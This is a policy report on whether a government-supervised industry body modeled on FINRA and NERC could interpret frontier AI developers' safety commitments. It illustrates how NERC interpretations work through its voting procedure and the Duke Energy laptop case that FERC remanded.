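# Self-regulatory organizations under public oversight as interpreters of AI safety commitments

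## What it means to have a supervised industry body interpret AI commitments

An AI commitment is a promise published by a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, about how it will handle the dangers of those models. The promise may be voluntary or part of a framework that the law requires the developer to publish. Its wording often allows more than one reading, and the developer usually decides which is right. One alternative is to have a self-regulatory organization (SRO) decide. An SRO is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, and in this arrangement a government agency would supervise it. The United States already regulates securities brokers and the electric grid this way.

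### Promises with more than one reading

Most AI commitments are in safety frameworks, documents in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply when they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research institute GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve frameworks by the AI model evaluation group METR, lists the capability threshold as the first shared element. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards.

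A model crosses the biology threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough to let them create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. But AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the text could mean the model has to help 0.01% of novices (one in ten thousand) or 100%, which hardly any model would ever do.

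Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is loosely worded at a later stage, the decision to release. Google DeepMind can release a model with capabilities that invite misuse if it judges that safeguards have brought the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". In making that judgment, it considers, among other things, what other public models can already do and how few safeguards they have. "Acceptable" could therefore mean a level that rises whenever a competitor is careless, though an outsider might take it to mean a fixed ceiling on harm. Google DeepMind concedes there that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

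OpenAI has already had to apply its commitment on the most dangerous models. If a model reaches the framework's Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out this level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on September 1, says the company had delayed parts of Astra's development. The company had paused certain training for two weeks after a separate security incident, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28. The same post confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level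 and said its safeguards were sufficient for release.

A strict reader would say that OpenAI did not halt, because it stopped only some of the work. A reader friendlier to OpenAI can reply that the clause lapses as soon as the company has "specified" the safeguards, and that it applies only once OpenAI has found a model Critical, which it did on September 1 with the new protections in place. On timing, another passage gives the strict reading some support, because it calls for extra safeguards on models merely forecast to reach the Critical level, but it does not use the word "halt". Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them affects weeks of training on a frontier model.

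OpenAI made that choice itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee appointed by the company's leadership, makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions on risk and release. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Nobody outside the company has a binding say. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, similarly criticizes Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

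Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, but acknowledges that parties may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. Anthropic thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which arguments are adequate.

Under state laws that are starting to take effect, a developer that reads its own safety commitments loosely risks a penalty if an attorney general and a court read them strictly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks,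 with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

A company's legal text and its voluntary text are sometimes separate documents. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California law. That framework repeats the "meaningful counterfactual assistance" threshold almost word for word, so the puzzle about novices now arises in a document with legal force. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its voluntary policy and deals with the statutory definition in a separate compliance framework, so the same term can have two meanings within one company.

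ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, points out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The meaning of the developer's own text therefore matters more. The same gap also limits what an interpreter could achieve, because interpreting a weak promise honestly does not strengthen it.

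### Private rule-writers and the agencies above them

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) writes rules and enforces them against its members, while a government agency reviews its rules and decisions. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists the key features as mandatory membership, industry funding and an agency with authority to direct or veto what the SRO does. A member that loses an enforcement case can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

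Congress has also used the model for futures trading and horse racing. Thomas says Congress turns to SROs when an industry is too technical and changes too fast for the federal bureaucracy to keep up. Thomas is an advocate who proposed an SRO for AI in April 2026. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom to hire and pay experts, though it has never done so.

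The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which must belong in order to trade, and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA under section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress gave the stock exchanges a policing role under the SEC in 1934 and extended the arrangement to dealers outside the exchanges in 1938, partly because the SEC would have had to be much larger to police thousands of small firms directly. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Substantial changes need public comment and the SEC's approval first.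 The SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative, though it rarely does.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, meaning the power plants, transmission lines and control centers whose failure can black out whole regions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. Utilities founded NERC in 1968, after a large blackout in the Northeast, and compliance was voluntary for decades. In August 2003 another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made the standards binding. Congress left the drafting to a private body, which could draw on the industry's engineers and work in Canada, where FERC has no authority. FERC can approve a proposed standard or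 remand it (send it back to NERC), but it cannot rewrite the text. It can also order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter, but NERC still drafts it, and the statute requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise.

The SEC can rewrite a FINRA rule it dislikes, whereas FERC has to send a NERC standard back and wait for NERC to revise it. FERC has more control over interpretations, though. Every formal NERC interpretation needs FERC's approval, while FINRA's staff can answer questions by letter without the SEC approving each answer.

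### Interpreting, amending and advising

A sign at a swimming pool reads "Children must be accompanied by an adult." A father asks whether his 17-year-old daughter may bring her little brother. If the manager answers that an adult is someone aged 18 or over, that is an interpretation, which explains what the existing text means without adding or removing any duty. If the manager puts up a new sign that lets anyone over 16 bring a child, that is an amendment, a change to the rule's text or scope. If the manager tells the father that a parent who stays within arm's reach will be fine, that is compliance guidance, advice on which conduct would satisfy the rule. A parent watching from a bench may also be following the rule.

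If a pool's sign says children must be accompanied, and the manager announces that "accompanied" means in the water, parents who have sat on the bench for years will call this a new duty. The manager will say the sign always meant it. Regulators have the same argument with more at stake, because a rule change has to go before the supervising agency and an informal answer often does not. A self-regulatory organization that wants to avoid review therefore has a reason to describe its amendments as interpretations. The distinction between amendments and interpretations also limits what staff may answer. According to FINRA's *Interpretive Questions*, its legal office can give guidance only on questions about how to interpret FINRA's rules.

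AI developers both interpret and change their own commitments, sometimes in one document. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk in practice, which both explains that phrase and changes OpenAI's duty.

Other changes are plainly amendments. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 (February 2026) separated the company's own plans from industry-wide recommendations that it says it cannot commit to following alone. Four more versions had followed by July 8. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because the text no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face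 breach*).

If a self-regulatory organization could rule on what a voluntary commitment means while the developer kept the power to amend it, an unwelcome ruling might last only until the next version. The ruling would still have some value, because the developer would have to publish new wording, which critics could compare with the old, instead of reinterpreting the promise without telling anyone. That is a modest gain, and it may be the most an interpreter can offer while the commitment stays voluntary.

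### Expertise and public accountability

Whether an SRO would do better than the alternatives depends on how they compare in expertise and public accountability. A developer interpreting its own framework has plenty of expertise but is accountable to almost nobody. A court's reasoning is public and open to appeal, but few judges have direct experience with AI training.

Expertise here means understanding the technology well enough to see what each reading of a commitment would do in practice. Anyone ruling on "halt further development" would need to know how a training run differs from a safety test of the same model, and would need access to the developer's internal records. A committee full of engineers is weaker evidence of expertise than the answers it gives. Those answers should settle the question asked, in terms practitioners can apply, and contain no technical mistakes for the agency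 or a court to find later. Experts are also expensive to hire. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress does not let civil servants earn, and also wants developers to lend staff to the SRO's technical committees.

Public accountability means that people outside the industry can see a decision, contest it and get it changed. Evidence of it includes published reasons, a chance to comment beforehand, a route of appeal and an agency with the power to refuse approval. A record of refusals is stronger evidence than the formal power alone. An agency that approves everything may not be reviewing carefully, or its SRO may be sending it good work, and the only way to tell is to look at what it approved.

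The two tests can conflict. Staff on loan from a developer know how its training works, but they also expect to be paid by it next year. ARI argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them, and the same objection applies to interpreting those rules. Thomas answers that rivals will police each other, since some firm always stands to gain when the SRO enforces a particular standard. That is plausible for a promise that only one company has made, but much less so for a word like "acceptable", which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use, because a loose reading would make compliance easier for both.

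## How NERC answers a formal request for interpretation

When a power company asks NERC what a reliability standard means, the companies that have to obey the standard vote on the answer. The answer has no effect until FERC approves it. Without that requirement, the industry could pick whichever reading costs it least. Section 7 of NERC's *Standard Processes Manual*, part of its Rules of Procedure, sets out the steps from question to approval.

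### Asking the question

Any organization "directly and materially" affected by the reliability of the grid may file a request for interpretation. This includes utilities and, presumably, factories that use a lot of power. The question must concern a requirement in a continent-wide standard that NERC's board has adopted, whether that version is in force or takes effect later.

NERC's *Request for Interpretation (RFI)* (2020) is a short form on which the requester copies out the requirement, describes the clarification it needs, and identifies the "material impact" that unclear wording or a wrong reading would have on itself or others. According to a note on the form, nobody can use an interpretation to change a standard. Under the manual, the requester also describes the specific circumstances behind the question. Asking for the impact and circumstances keeps out purely academic questions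 and gives the people who write the answer a real situation to test each reading against.

NERC's standards and legal staff review the request and make a recommendation, but the Standards Committee decides. The committee has elected members and manages the writing of standards under the board's direction. It may reject a request if the standard's wording is already plain, if the record of the standard's development and approval contains the answer, or if a current or planned drafting project can address the issue. It may also reject a question about any part of a standard other than its requirements and the attachments they refer to. Other requests may be rejected because they aren't about meaning, such as those that seek to change a standard's scope, propose a new or modified standard, or ask NERC to approve a particular way of complying. NERC's web page *Request For Interpretation (RFI)*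 adds the example of a request that identifies a gap or weakness in the standard. The committee must send the requester a written explanation within 10 business days of a rejection.

A recent argument over one word helps show why NERC refuses to approve ways of complying. CIP-014-4, a new version of the physical security standard, requires transmission owners to identify which of their substations could destabilize the grid if an attacker disabled them. That calculation assumes an electrical fault. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), the papers for the June board meeting, records a complaint that the word "Fault" was unclear and a suggestion that the standard specify a three-phase fault, generally the most severe type. The drafting team kept the word because other faults are sometimes worse, and left each company to justify the type of fault it chose.

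A transmission owner could ask NERC whether "Fault" includes a single-phase fault, because that question is about what a word means. The committee might still reject the request, since the drafting team's view is now in the record. The owner could not ask NERC to confirm that its own study, using the fault it chose, satisfies the standard. Under the manual, such questions go to the staff who monitor and enforce compliance.

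The manual does not spell out the reasons for the refusal, but they are good ones. Whether a study is good enough depends on one company's network, which the hundred or so other companies in a ballot cannot check. An interpretation also applies to every company, so if NERC approved one method, auditors would probably start requiring it of the others. The company that asked would be nearly immune from enforcement.

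The power to reject a question because a standard's words are plain is more troubling. A committee that rejects a question on that ground has taken a view of what the words mean. Under the manual, that view goes neither to the industry for a vote nor to FERC for approval, so FERC's approval power covers only the answers NERC gives. The requester can appeal, but only over procedure. It has 30 days to complain to NERC's director of standards, who has 45 days to reply. If the requester is not satisfied with the reply, a five-person panel appointed by the board hears the case. The panel can return the matter to the Standards Committee, but it cannot approve or rewrite an interpretation or review the technical content of a decision.

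### Voting on the answer

If the committee accepts a request, staff assemble a drafting team with relevant expertise, and the committee approves its membership. The team has no fixed deadline but must work "as soon as practical". Staff check that the draft is a valid interpretation before the committee releases it for comment, and again after the vote.

The first comment period lasts at least 45 days. Any interested party can comment, including FERC's staff, so the agency can warn of problems long before NERC asks for its approval. Companies join the pool of voters during the first 30 days and vote during the last 10. If the comments persuade the team to make significant changes, it holds another comment period, which can be as short as 30 days, and another vote. There is no limit on the number of rounds.

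Once the team has stopped changing the text, it answers the comments in writing and holds a final ballot of at least 10 days. Earlier votes carry over unless members change them. The team can skip the final ballot if the previous one reached 85% approval.

Voters are grouped into segments by their role in the electricity business, such as generators, power marketers and end users, and government bodies also have a segment. A ballot is valid if at least 75% of the pool responds, including those who abstain. Approval requires two-thirds of the weighted vote. Each segment normally has one vote regardless of its size, but a segment with fewer than ten voters gets only a tenth of a vote per voter. The calculation excludes abstentions. It also excludes negative votes submitted without comments, except in the final ballot.

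Suppose that 120 companies join a pool to vote on an interpretation and 100 respond, a quorum of 83%. Five of them abstain, and the other 95 vote as shown in the table. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Segment | Yes | No, with comments | Segment's weight | Weighted yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 24 | 36 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Generators | 16 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Marketers | 9 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
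| Small customers | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Total | 54 | 41 | 3.5 | 2.60 |

The transmission owners cast 60 votes, 24 of them (40%) in favor, so their segment contributes 0.40. The five small customers all vote yes, but their segment has half the normal weight, so it contributes 0.50. Weighted approval is 2.60 divided by 3.5, or 74%, and the interpretation passes. On a simple headcount, it would have received 57% and failed.

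It would also have failed if NERC had divided by the number of segments voting, as the main text of the manual calls for, because 2.60 divided by four is 65%. A footnote reduces the weight of small segments in the total as well, which changes the result in this invented case.

Equal weighting stops a large segment from outvoting the others, but it doesn't prevent the adoption of a reading that suits every segment. If owners, generators and marketers all save money under a loose reading of a requirement, they can pass it by a wide margin, and customers who would prefer a stricter one have little weight unless at least ten of them vote. A similar ballot among AI developers would also have too few voters, because only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks. If three of twelve didn't vote, the developers' segment would fall below full weight, and a handful of firms could decide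 its vote.

Still, the industry sometimes resists proposals. According to the board papers, CIP-014-4, the standard involved in the argument about faults, won 12% approval in July 2024, 47% that November, 57% in July 2025 and 79% in May 2026. Some objections were technical and others were about money, including a complaint that owners with no critical substations would have to repeat their studies every 36 months instead of every 60.

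Interpretations go through the same kind of ballot as standards, definitions and implementation plans, which usually fail their first vote. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft published in August, reports that 82% of first ballots and 59% of third ballots on these documents have failed so far this year. Before December 2022, 46% of third ballots failed. NERC's staff partly blame the number of high-priority projects that companies now have to vote on. The figures don't cover interpretations, and a short clarification should pass more easily.

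An interpretation that passes goes to NERC's board. If the board adopts it, NERC files it with FERC, and with Canadian authorities where they have the power to approve it. Once approved, it remains in effect until a later version of the standard incorporates it or makes it obsolete.

FERC can be much quicker when it explains its own words. In June 2025 it ordered NERC to extend a cybersecurity standard further into what it called the "CIP-networked environment" (CIP stands for critical infrastructure protection). On July 25 NERC asked whether the phrase covered all the traffic on a network segment or only the communication between certain security devices. FERC answered on August 21 that it covered only the communication between those devices. The answer took 27 days, less than the first comment period on a NERC interpretation, and required no vote.

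### When the words are the problem

If voters reject a draft interpretation and the drafting team cannot win them over without changing the requirement itself, the team reports this to the Standards Committee. It may also file a standard authorization request, the form that starts a project to write or amend a standard. NERC tells the requester in writing and posts the outcome. Until the standard is amended, which may take years, the requester must comply with the existing wording without an official interpretation of it.

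A drafting team may also file an authorization request to amend the standard alongside its interpretation if the question exposed a risk that the standard does not cover. The board learns of the recommended amendment when it receives the interpretation.

FERC took the same approach to two interpretations in December 2010. The first, in FERC's *Interpretation of Protection System Reliability Standard* (2010), concerned the maintenance and testing of protection systems, the equipment that detects faults and disconnects the affected parts of the grid. The request came from a working group of the regional entities, which themselves monitor and enforce compliance alongside NERC. FERC proposed to accept NERC's answer and to order NERC to close the gaps in the standard that the answer revealed.

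The other case concerned the word "degraded" as applied to special protection systems, automatic schemes that take corrective action when something goes wrong on the grid. FERC (2010) proposed to approve NERC's interpretation because it was consistent with the existing standards and did not expand or change them. But FERC was concerned that the interpretation did not require companies to report a system that had lost a communication channel. It proposed to order NERC to modify the standards, rather than reject the interpretation and press NERC to find the duty in the existing words.

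In both cases FERC was willing to accept a reading that left the grid less protected than it wanted, because it had another way to get stronger wording. A supervising agency without that other power would be under more pressure to stretch an interpretation, and under current law an AI regulator could easily be in that position. FERC has also remanded some interpretations, including NERC's answer to Duke Energy about the phrase "essential to the operation".

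### How often companies ask

NERC posts each interpretation on the web page of the standard it interprets and lists rejected requests separately. It does not appear to publish totals for requests, approvals or rejections, so it is hard to establish how these numbers have changed over time.

The limited evidence available suggests that formal requests are now uncommon. NERC's August 2026 plan lists 22 open projects, and judging by their titles, none is an interpretation. The plan also reports no interpretation requests about seven standards that took effect in 2016 and are due for review. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because NERC was explaining why those reviews could wait, and the seven standards have caused little trouble of any kind.

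The standards may have become clearer. The procedure may also discourage companies from asking. An answer has to pass through a drafting team, at least one industry vote, the board and FERC, so a company that expects an audit next spring gains little from requesting one. The request may also draw attention to the company's doubts about whether it complies. Many of its questions will be about how to comply, which the formal procedure excludes.

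### Questions about how to comply

From about 2010 to 2012, NERC dealt with many practical questions through Compliance Application Notices, in which its compliance staff explained to auditors how to apply particular requirements. Staff could issue the notices without an industry ballot, and companies objected that some of them added duties that were not in the standards.

The objection was serious. If an auditor uses a notice as the test, a company that follows the standard but departs from the notice can end up defending itself against an alleged violation. The notice then in effect amends the standard. But auditors have to apply vague requirements somehow, and a company is better off knowing their approach before the audit.

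NERC replaced the notices with two kinds of document, which it presented to companies at a workshop that fall (NERC, 2015). Implementation Guidance gives examples of ways to comply. Industry groups write it and submit it to NERC and the regional entities for endorsement. Practice guides describe how the staff of NERC and the regional entities monitor and enforce compliance. The staff write these guides, sometimes after discussions with industry, and post them so that companies can see what to expect.

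An organization has to prequalify before it can submit Implementation Guidance, and NERC's board approved the latest version of the procedure for doing so in February 2026. Neither kind of document goes to an industry ballot or needs FERC's approval.

Neither endorsed guidance nor a practice guide can create a duty, because the only enforceable parts of a reliability standard are its requirements, the provisions on whom it applies to, and its effective dates. Endorsed guidance still influences audits because the auditors work for the organizations that endorsed it. A company that has followed an endorsed example can expect auditors to defer to that example if it fits the company's equipment and circumstances. A company may use another method, but it must justify that method without the support of an endorsement. A practice guide offers less protection because it describes how auditors work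 and does not endorse a way of complying.

Staff no longer write the examples of compliance, which answers the complaint about the old notices, which could add to a requirement without a vote. But the industry now writes the examples, and a lenient one endorsed by staff could weaken a requirement without FERC approving the change. The main safeguard is the judgment of the staff who decide what to endorse.

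NERC can also give advice quickly through alerts and guidelines, and this year it has used both to address the data centers and cryptocurrency mines that are putting new strains on the grid. On May 4, 2026, it issued an alert with seven "essential actions" for grid companies, after a board vote but no industry ballot. The companies had until August 3 to report what they were doing. NERC also published a guideline that it describes as voluntary and non-binding. In its June presentation to the board, NERC described the alerts and the guideline as stopgaps until it can write binding standards, the first of which it plans to file with FERC by the end of the year. Because the guideline is labeled as advice, it is less open to the objection that defeated the notices.

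### The reform of the standards process

NERC's board decided in February 2025 that standards took too long to write and set up a task force, with a non-voting member from FERC, to redesign the process. That summer, NERC (2025) presented the industry with options including outsourcing the drafting, creating a standing body of voters, and adopting a notice-and-comment process for proposed standards. The final recommendations, which the board accepted on February 12, 2026, kept an industry ballot but moved it to the end of the process.

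*Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing*, by Shockley, the head of a compliance consultancy, gives the fullest account of the new design. Twice a year, anyone will be able to propose a project, and committees will decide which ones go ahead. NERC's staff will then write the first draft with help from AI tools, and a pool of more than 75 outside experts will refine it. Companies will raise objections during the comment periods, when NERC may also hold non-binding straw polls. A single 30-day ballot will follow, open to registered voters who took part in at least one comment period. Approval will still require a two-thirds weighted majority. If the ballot fails, NERC can hold at most one more. The process is meant to take 12 to 18 months from proposal to adoption. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that urgent projects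 would have a faster route.

None of this is in force yet, so the existing manual still applies. NERC took informal comments on the draft rules in May and June 2026. According to Texas RE (2026), the regional entity for Texas, a formal comment period followed from August 26 to October 26, and companies voted on the revised manual in the last ten days of that period. NERC's staff plan to bring the full set of rule changes to the board in spring 2027 and expect the new process to be fully in place in the second half of that year.

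The reform is aimed at standards and will probably leave the definition of a valid interpretation unchanged. NERC told its board in June that most of the changes to the manual were in Section 4, which covers the writing of standards, and its summary did not mention Section 7. (NERC revised Section 7 separately in 2018, and *Consideration of Comments* (2018) records responses from about 92 companies.) But the reform would still affect interpretations, because Section 7 uses the ballot process in Section 4. A drafting team can now keep revising an answer until it wins two-thirds of the vote. If the link between the sections remains, the team would have at most two attempts, and more requests would end without an answer or with a proposal to amend the standard.

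The Standards Committee, which currently decides whether a request goes forward, is due to be abolished. Its work on standards would pass to NERC's staff and a new subcommittee that could pause or stop a project at any stage. Presumably the subcommittee would also decide which requests for interpretation to accept, but Section 7 will have to be amended to provide for that.

NERC also proposes to change the voting by merging the segments for large and small end users, and those for generators and marketers. Each merged pair would have one full vote instead of two, so large and small end users would lose weight relative to unchanged segments. A broader public interest segment would replace the government segment and exclude the authorities that approve NERC's standards.

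Shockley mainly worries about who writes the first draft. Volunteers from the companies that operate the grid do it now. He argues that whoever chooses the AI tool's instructions and reference material will build a point of view into every draft, and that experts reviewing a finished text tend to miss what it leaves out. He advises companies that have to comply with the standards, so he has reason to favor a larger role for them, but his point about reviewers is fair. In its June papers, NERC was more tentative about the technology and said it was still exploring AI drafting. If NERC staff took over drafting interpretations too, the people proposing what a requirement means would work for the organization that enforces it. The companies would still vote, and FERC would still have to approve the result.

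## Duke Energy's question about "essential to the operation"

In 2010 Duke Energy, a large US power company, asked NERC whether the laptops its staff used to access grid control systems remotely needed the same protection as the control room. The industry voted by a wide margin for an answer that would have excused many of those laptops. FERC refused to approve it, and nearly 32 months after NERC accepted the question, Duke still had no official answer.

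### Why the laptops mattered

Duke Energy asked about CIP-002, a cybersecurity standard that required companies to list their critical assets and their critical cyber assets. Critical assets were the facilities and equipment whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid. Critical cyber assets were the computers, networks, software and data "essential to the operation" of a critical asset. A device counted as a critical cyber asset only if it also had one of three kinds of connection, such as a dial-up line.

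According to Peterson, who writes about the security of industrial systems, putting a device on the second list triggered many technical, administrative and physical requirements. One of them, in a companion standard called CIP-006, was to keep the device inside a "six-wall" border, meaning a space enclosed on all sides, including the floor and ceiling. A utility can enclose a control room this way, but not the home of an engineer who logs in at night to fix a fault.

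Duke made a similar point in its request (NERC, *Request for an Interpretation of a Reliability Standard*, 2010). It said that companies could not put all the physical controls around a remote laptop, so a strict reading would end remote support and make the grid less reliable. Duke wanted to protect the laptops with the electronic controls in another standard, CIP-005. But if an engineer can operate the grid from a laptop, so can an attacker who takes over the laptop.

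CIP-002 gave examples of critical cyber assets at control centers, including systems for monitoring and control and for exchanging data between utilities. Duke asked whether every such system had to be listed as a critical cyber asset or whether these were only examples to consider. It also asked what "essential to the operation" meant, and whether the phrase covered a device that "may" be used to operate a critical asset but is not "required". Duke considered the laptops valuable but did not think operations literally depended on them.

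Duke's second question was partly about how to comply, which NERC excludes from formal interpretations. MidAmerican Energy, another utility, objected that Duke was really asking whether remote laptops had to meet the standard. According to NERC's summary of the comments, the drafting team replied that the laptops only illustrated why the word "essential" needed explaining. That reply was generous to Duke, although it is hard to see how anyone could have explained the word usefully without deciding whether the standard covered the laptops.

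### Two drafts and two ballots

In its first draft, the team treated the examples as merely illustrative, and few people objected. On the second question, the team proposed that any device becomes a critical cyber asset "when used to perform a function essential to the operation" of a critical asset. It gave the example of an operator's console in a control room.

Most of the companies that commented disliked this answer, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments on Interpretation of CIP-002-1*. Many complained that it explained "essential" by repeating the word. Others thought it expanded the standard. Kansas City Power & Light said the answer might cover an administrator's workstation, because maintenance is essential, then any machine used to reach that workstation, and so on without end. San Diego Gas & Electric argued that a device can perform an essential function without being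 essential itself, because another device could do the same job.

The staff of Ohio's utilities commission had the opposite worry. The draft would not require protection for a backup laptop fully equipped to control grid equipment as long as nobody was using it that way. An attacker who took over the laptop could do a great deal of harm, even if losing it might do none. The staff wanted to replace "used" with "configured and equipped".

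The team sided with the companies. In its second draft, "essential" meant "inherent to" or "necessary". A device that staff could use but did not require was not essential, nor was one merely "valuable to" the operation of a critical asset. In the final text, NERC explained that "required" meant the critical asset "cannot function as intended" without the device.

ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional entities that audit companies, warned that this could leave the cybersecurity standards with nothing to protect. Companies design their control systems to keep working after any single failure. A control room with two consoles can function if either one fails, so neither is "required". The Southwest Power Pool Regional Entity, another auditor, asked the team to state that a company could not consider redundancy when deciding what was essential.

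The team replied that redundancy was not a consideration and that its answer did not change that. But it would not add the statement, because its job was to interpret the requirement as written and it thought the suggested additions would expand it. This reply was weak, because anyone who applied the team's definition literally would have to ask whether the critical asset could function without the device, and a spare is often the reason it can.

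The objections had little effect on the vote. NERC's *Ballot Results* (2012) shows 268 votes in favor, eight against and 28 abstentions in the final ballot. Four of the votes against came from MidAmerican, which thought a dictionary definition was enough. Two more came from ReliabilityFirst and the Southwest Power Pool Regional Entity, although four other members of their segment voted in favor.

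The vote would also have affected one of the compliance notices that NERC's staff were then writing for auditors. According to a commenter on the first draft, that notice classified devices as critical cyber assets if they had the "capability and purpose" of controlling grid equipment remotely. The drafting team expected that NERC might withdraw the notice once FERC approved the interpretation. The industry would then have replaced the staff's strict reading with its own more lenient one.

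NERC's *Interpretation 2010-05 CIP-002-1 Requirement R3 for Duke Energy*, the project's web page, gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 31, 2010 | Duke submits its first version of the request |
| July 22 and 27, 2010 | Duke submits a revised version, and NERC accepts it |
| September 8 to October 8, 2010 | First comment round: 39 sets of comments from about 75 companies |
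| February 8 to March 23, 2012 | Second comment round: 33 sets of comments from about 58 companies |
| March 14 to 23, 2012 | First ballot: 294 of 328 members respond, 94.71% weighted approval |
| April 20 to 30, 2012 | Final ballot: 304 of 328 members respond, 94.61% weighted approval |
| May 9, 2012 | NERC's board adopts the interpretation |
| August 1, 2012 | NERC files it with FERC |
| March 21, 2013 | FERC remands it |

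The interpretation took 32 months, and FERC held it for less than eight of them. Half of the 32 months passed between the two comment rounds, while the drafting team rewrote its answer. NERC also set up a dedicated team for cybersecurity interpretations around that time, which may account for some of the delay.

On August 20, NERC had to correct its filing. The examples Duke had asked about were no longer in CIP-002-4, the latest version of the standard, and the phrase "essential to the operation of the Critical Asset" had moved to a different requirement. FERC had approved that version in April 2012, while the industry was still voting.

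### FERC's reasons for the remand

In its *Order on Interpretation of Reliability Standard* (2013), FERC agreed with NERC that the examples were only illustrative, but rejected NERC's answer on "essential to the operation".

FERC did not dispute NERC's definition of "essential" as "inherent to or necessary", but argued that NERC had applied it wrongly. FERC reasoned that when an employee or contractor uses a laptop to control a critical asset, the laptop is necessary to the asset's operation for as long as that use lasts. It did not matter to FERC that the asset could sometimes run without human intervention, or that the person could have used another device.

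FERC also worried about security, writing that NERC's reading would "create a window into the EMS network". An EMS, or energy management system, is the software operators use to monitor and control power plants and transmission lines. A laptop connected to it over the internet can give its user the same control as a console that the standards protect. FERC cited an audit of a company that had left workstations and laptops off its list even though people were using them to control an EMS remotely.

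Finally, FERC cited a guideline NERC had published in 2010 to help companies make their lists. Under the guideline, a device could be essential if it "participates in, or is capable of" essential control, and redundancy was not a factor. FERC concluded that NERC had not adequately justified leaving the laptops unprotected or explained how this was consistent with the standard.

FERC's reading is close to the draft the companies rejected in 2010, and the two auditors had already raised the problem of redundancy. FERC's main contribution was therefore to give a second hearing to objections that had lost a vote 268 to eight. Unlike the companies that outvoted the auditors, FERC would not have had to pay to protect the laptops. It could also draw on what audits had found at individual companies, which may easily go unnoticed in an industry-wide ballot.

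FERC's review was less useful for settling the question. FERC remanded the whole interpretation because NERC had put both answers to a single vote, so Duke did not get an approved answer even on the examples, where FERC and NERC agreed. Commenters in 2010 had told the drafting team that they would have voted differently on the two answers. In response, the team split the questions on its comment form, but NERC still held a single vote.

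### Did FERC change the standard?

Alrich (2013), a specialist in grid cybersecurity, argued in *Meanwhile Back at CIP V3 Ranch* that the order allowed FERC to change a standard while claiming only to interpret it. He objected to FERC's reliance on a guideline that was not part of the standard, that the industry had never voted on, and that FERC had never approved. If FERC could reject an interpretation based on such a document, it could add duties without the ballot that an amendment requires. Alrich took no position on whether FERC was right about laptops.

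NERC had a similar concern. On April 22, 2013, it asked FERC to confirm that the discussion of the guideline was only illustrative, that the meaning of the standards comes from the standards themselves, and that FERC had not brought every laptop within the standard.

The order gives the criticism some support. The guideline listed conditions under which a device "could be considered essential", but FERC gave this advice more force by writing that the laptops "would be" essential under what it called the guideline's definition. The phrase "capable of" is also broader than FERC's own argument, which covered a laptop only while someone was using it for control. If "capable of" were the test, a company might have to list every laptop with the right software, even those nobody had ever used for control, so NERC was right to ask about that.

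But FERC's main argument for the remand did not depend on the guideline. That argument came first in the order and relied on the wording of the standard and NERC's own definition of "essential". FERC then introduced the guideline as consistent with its concerns.

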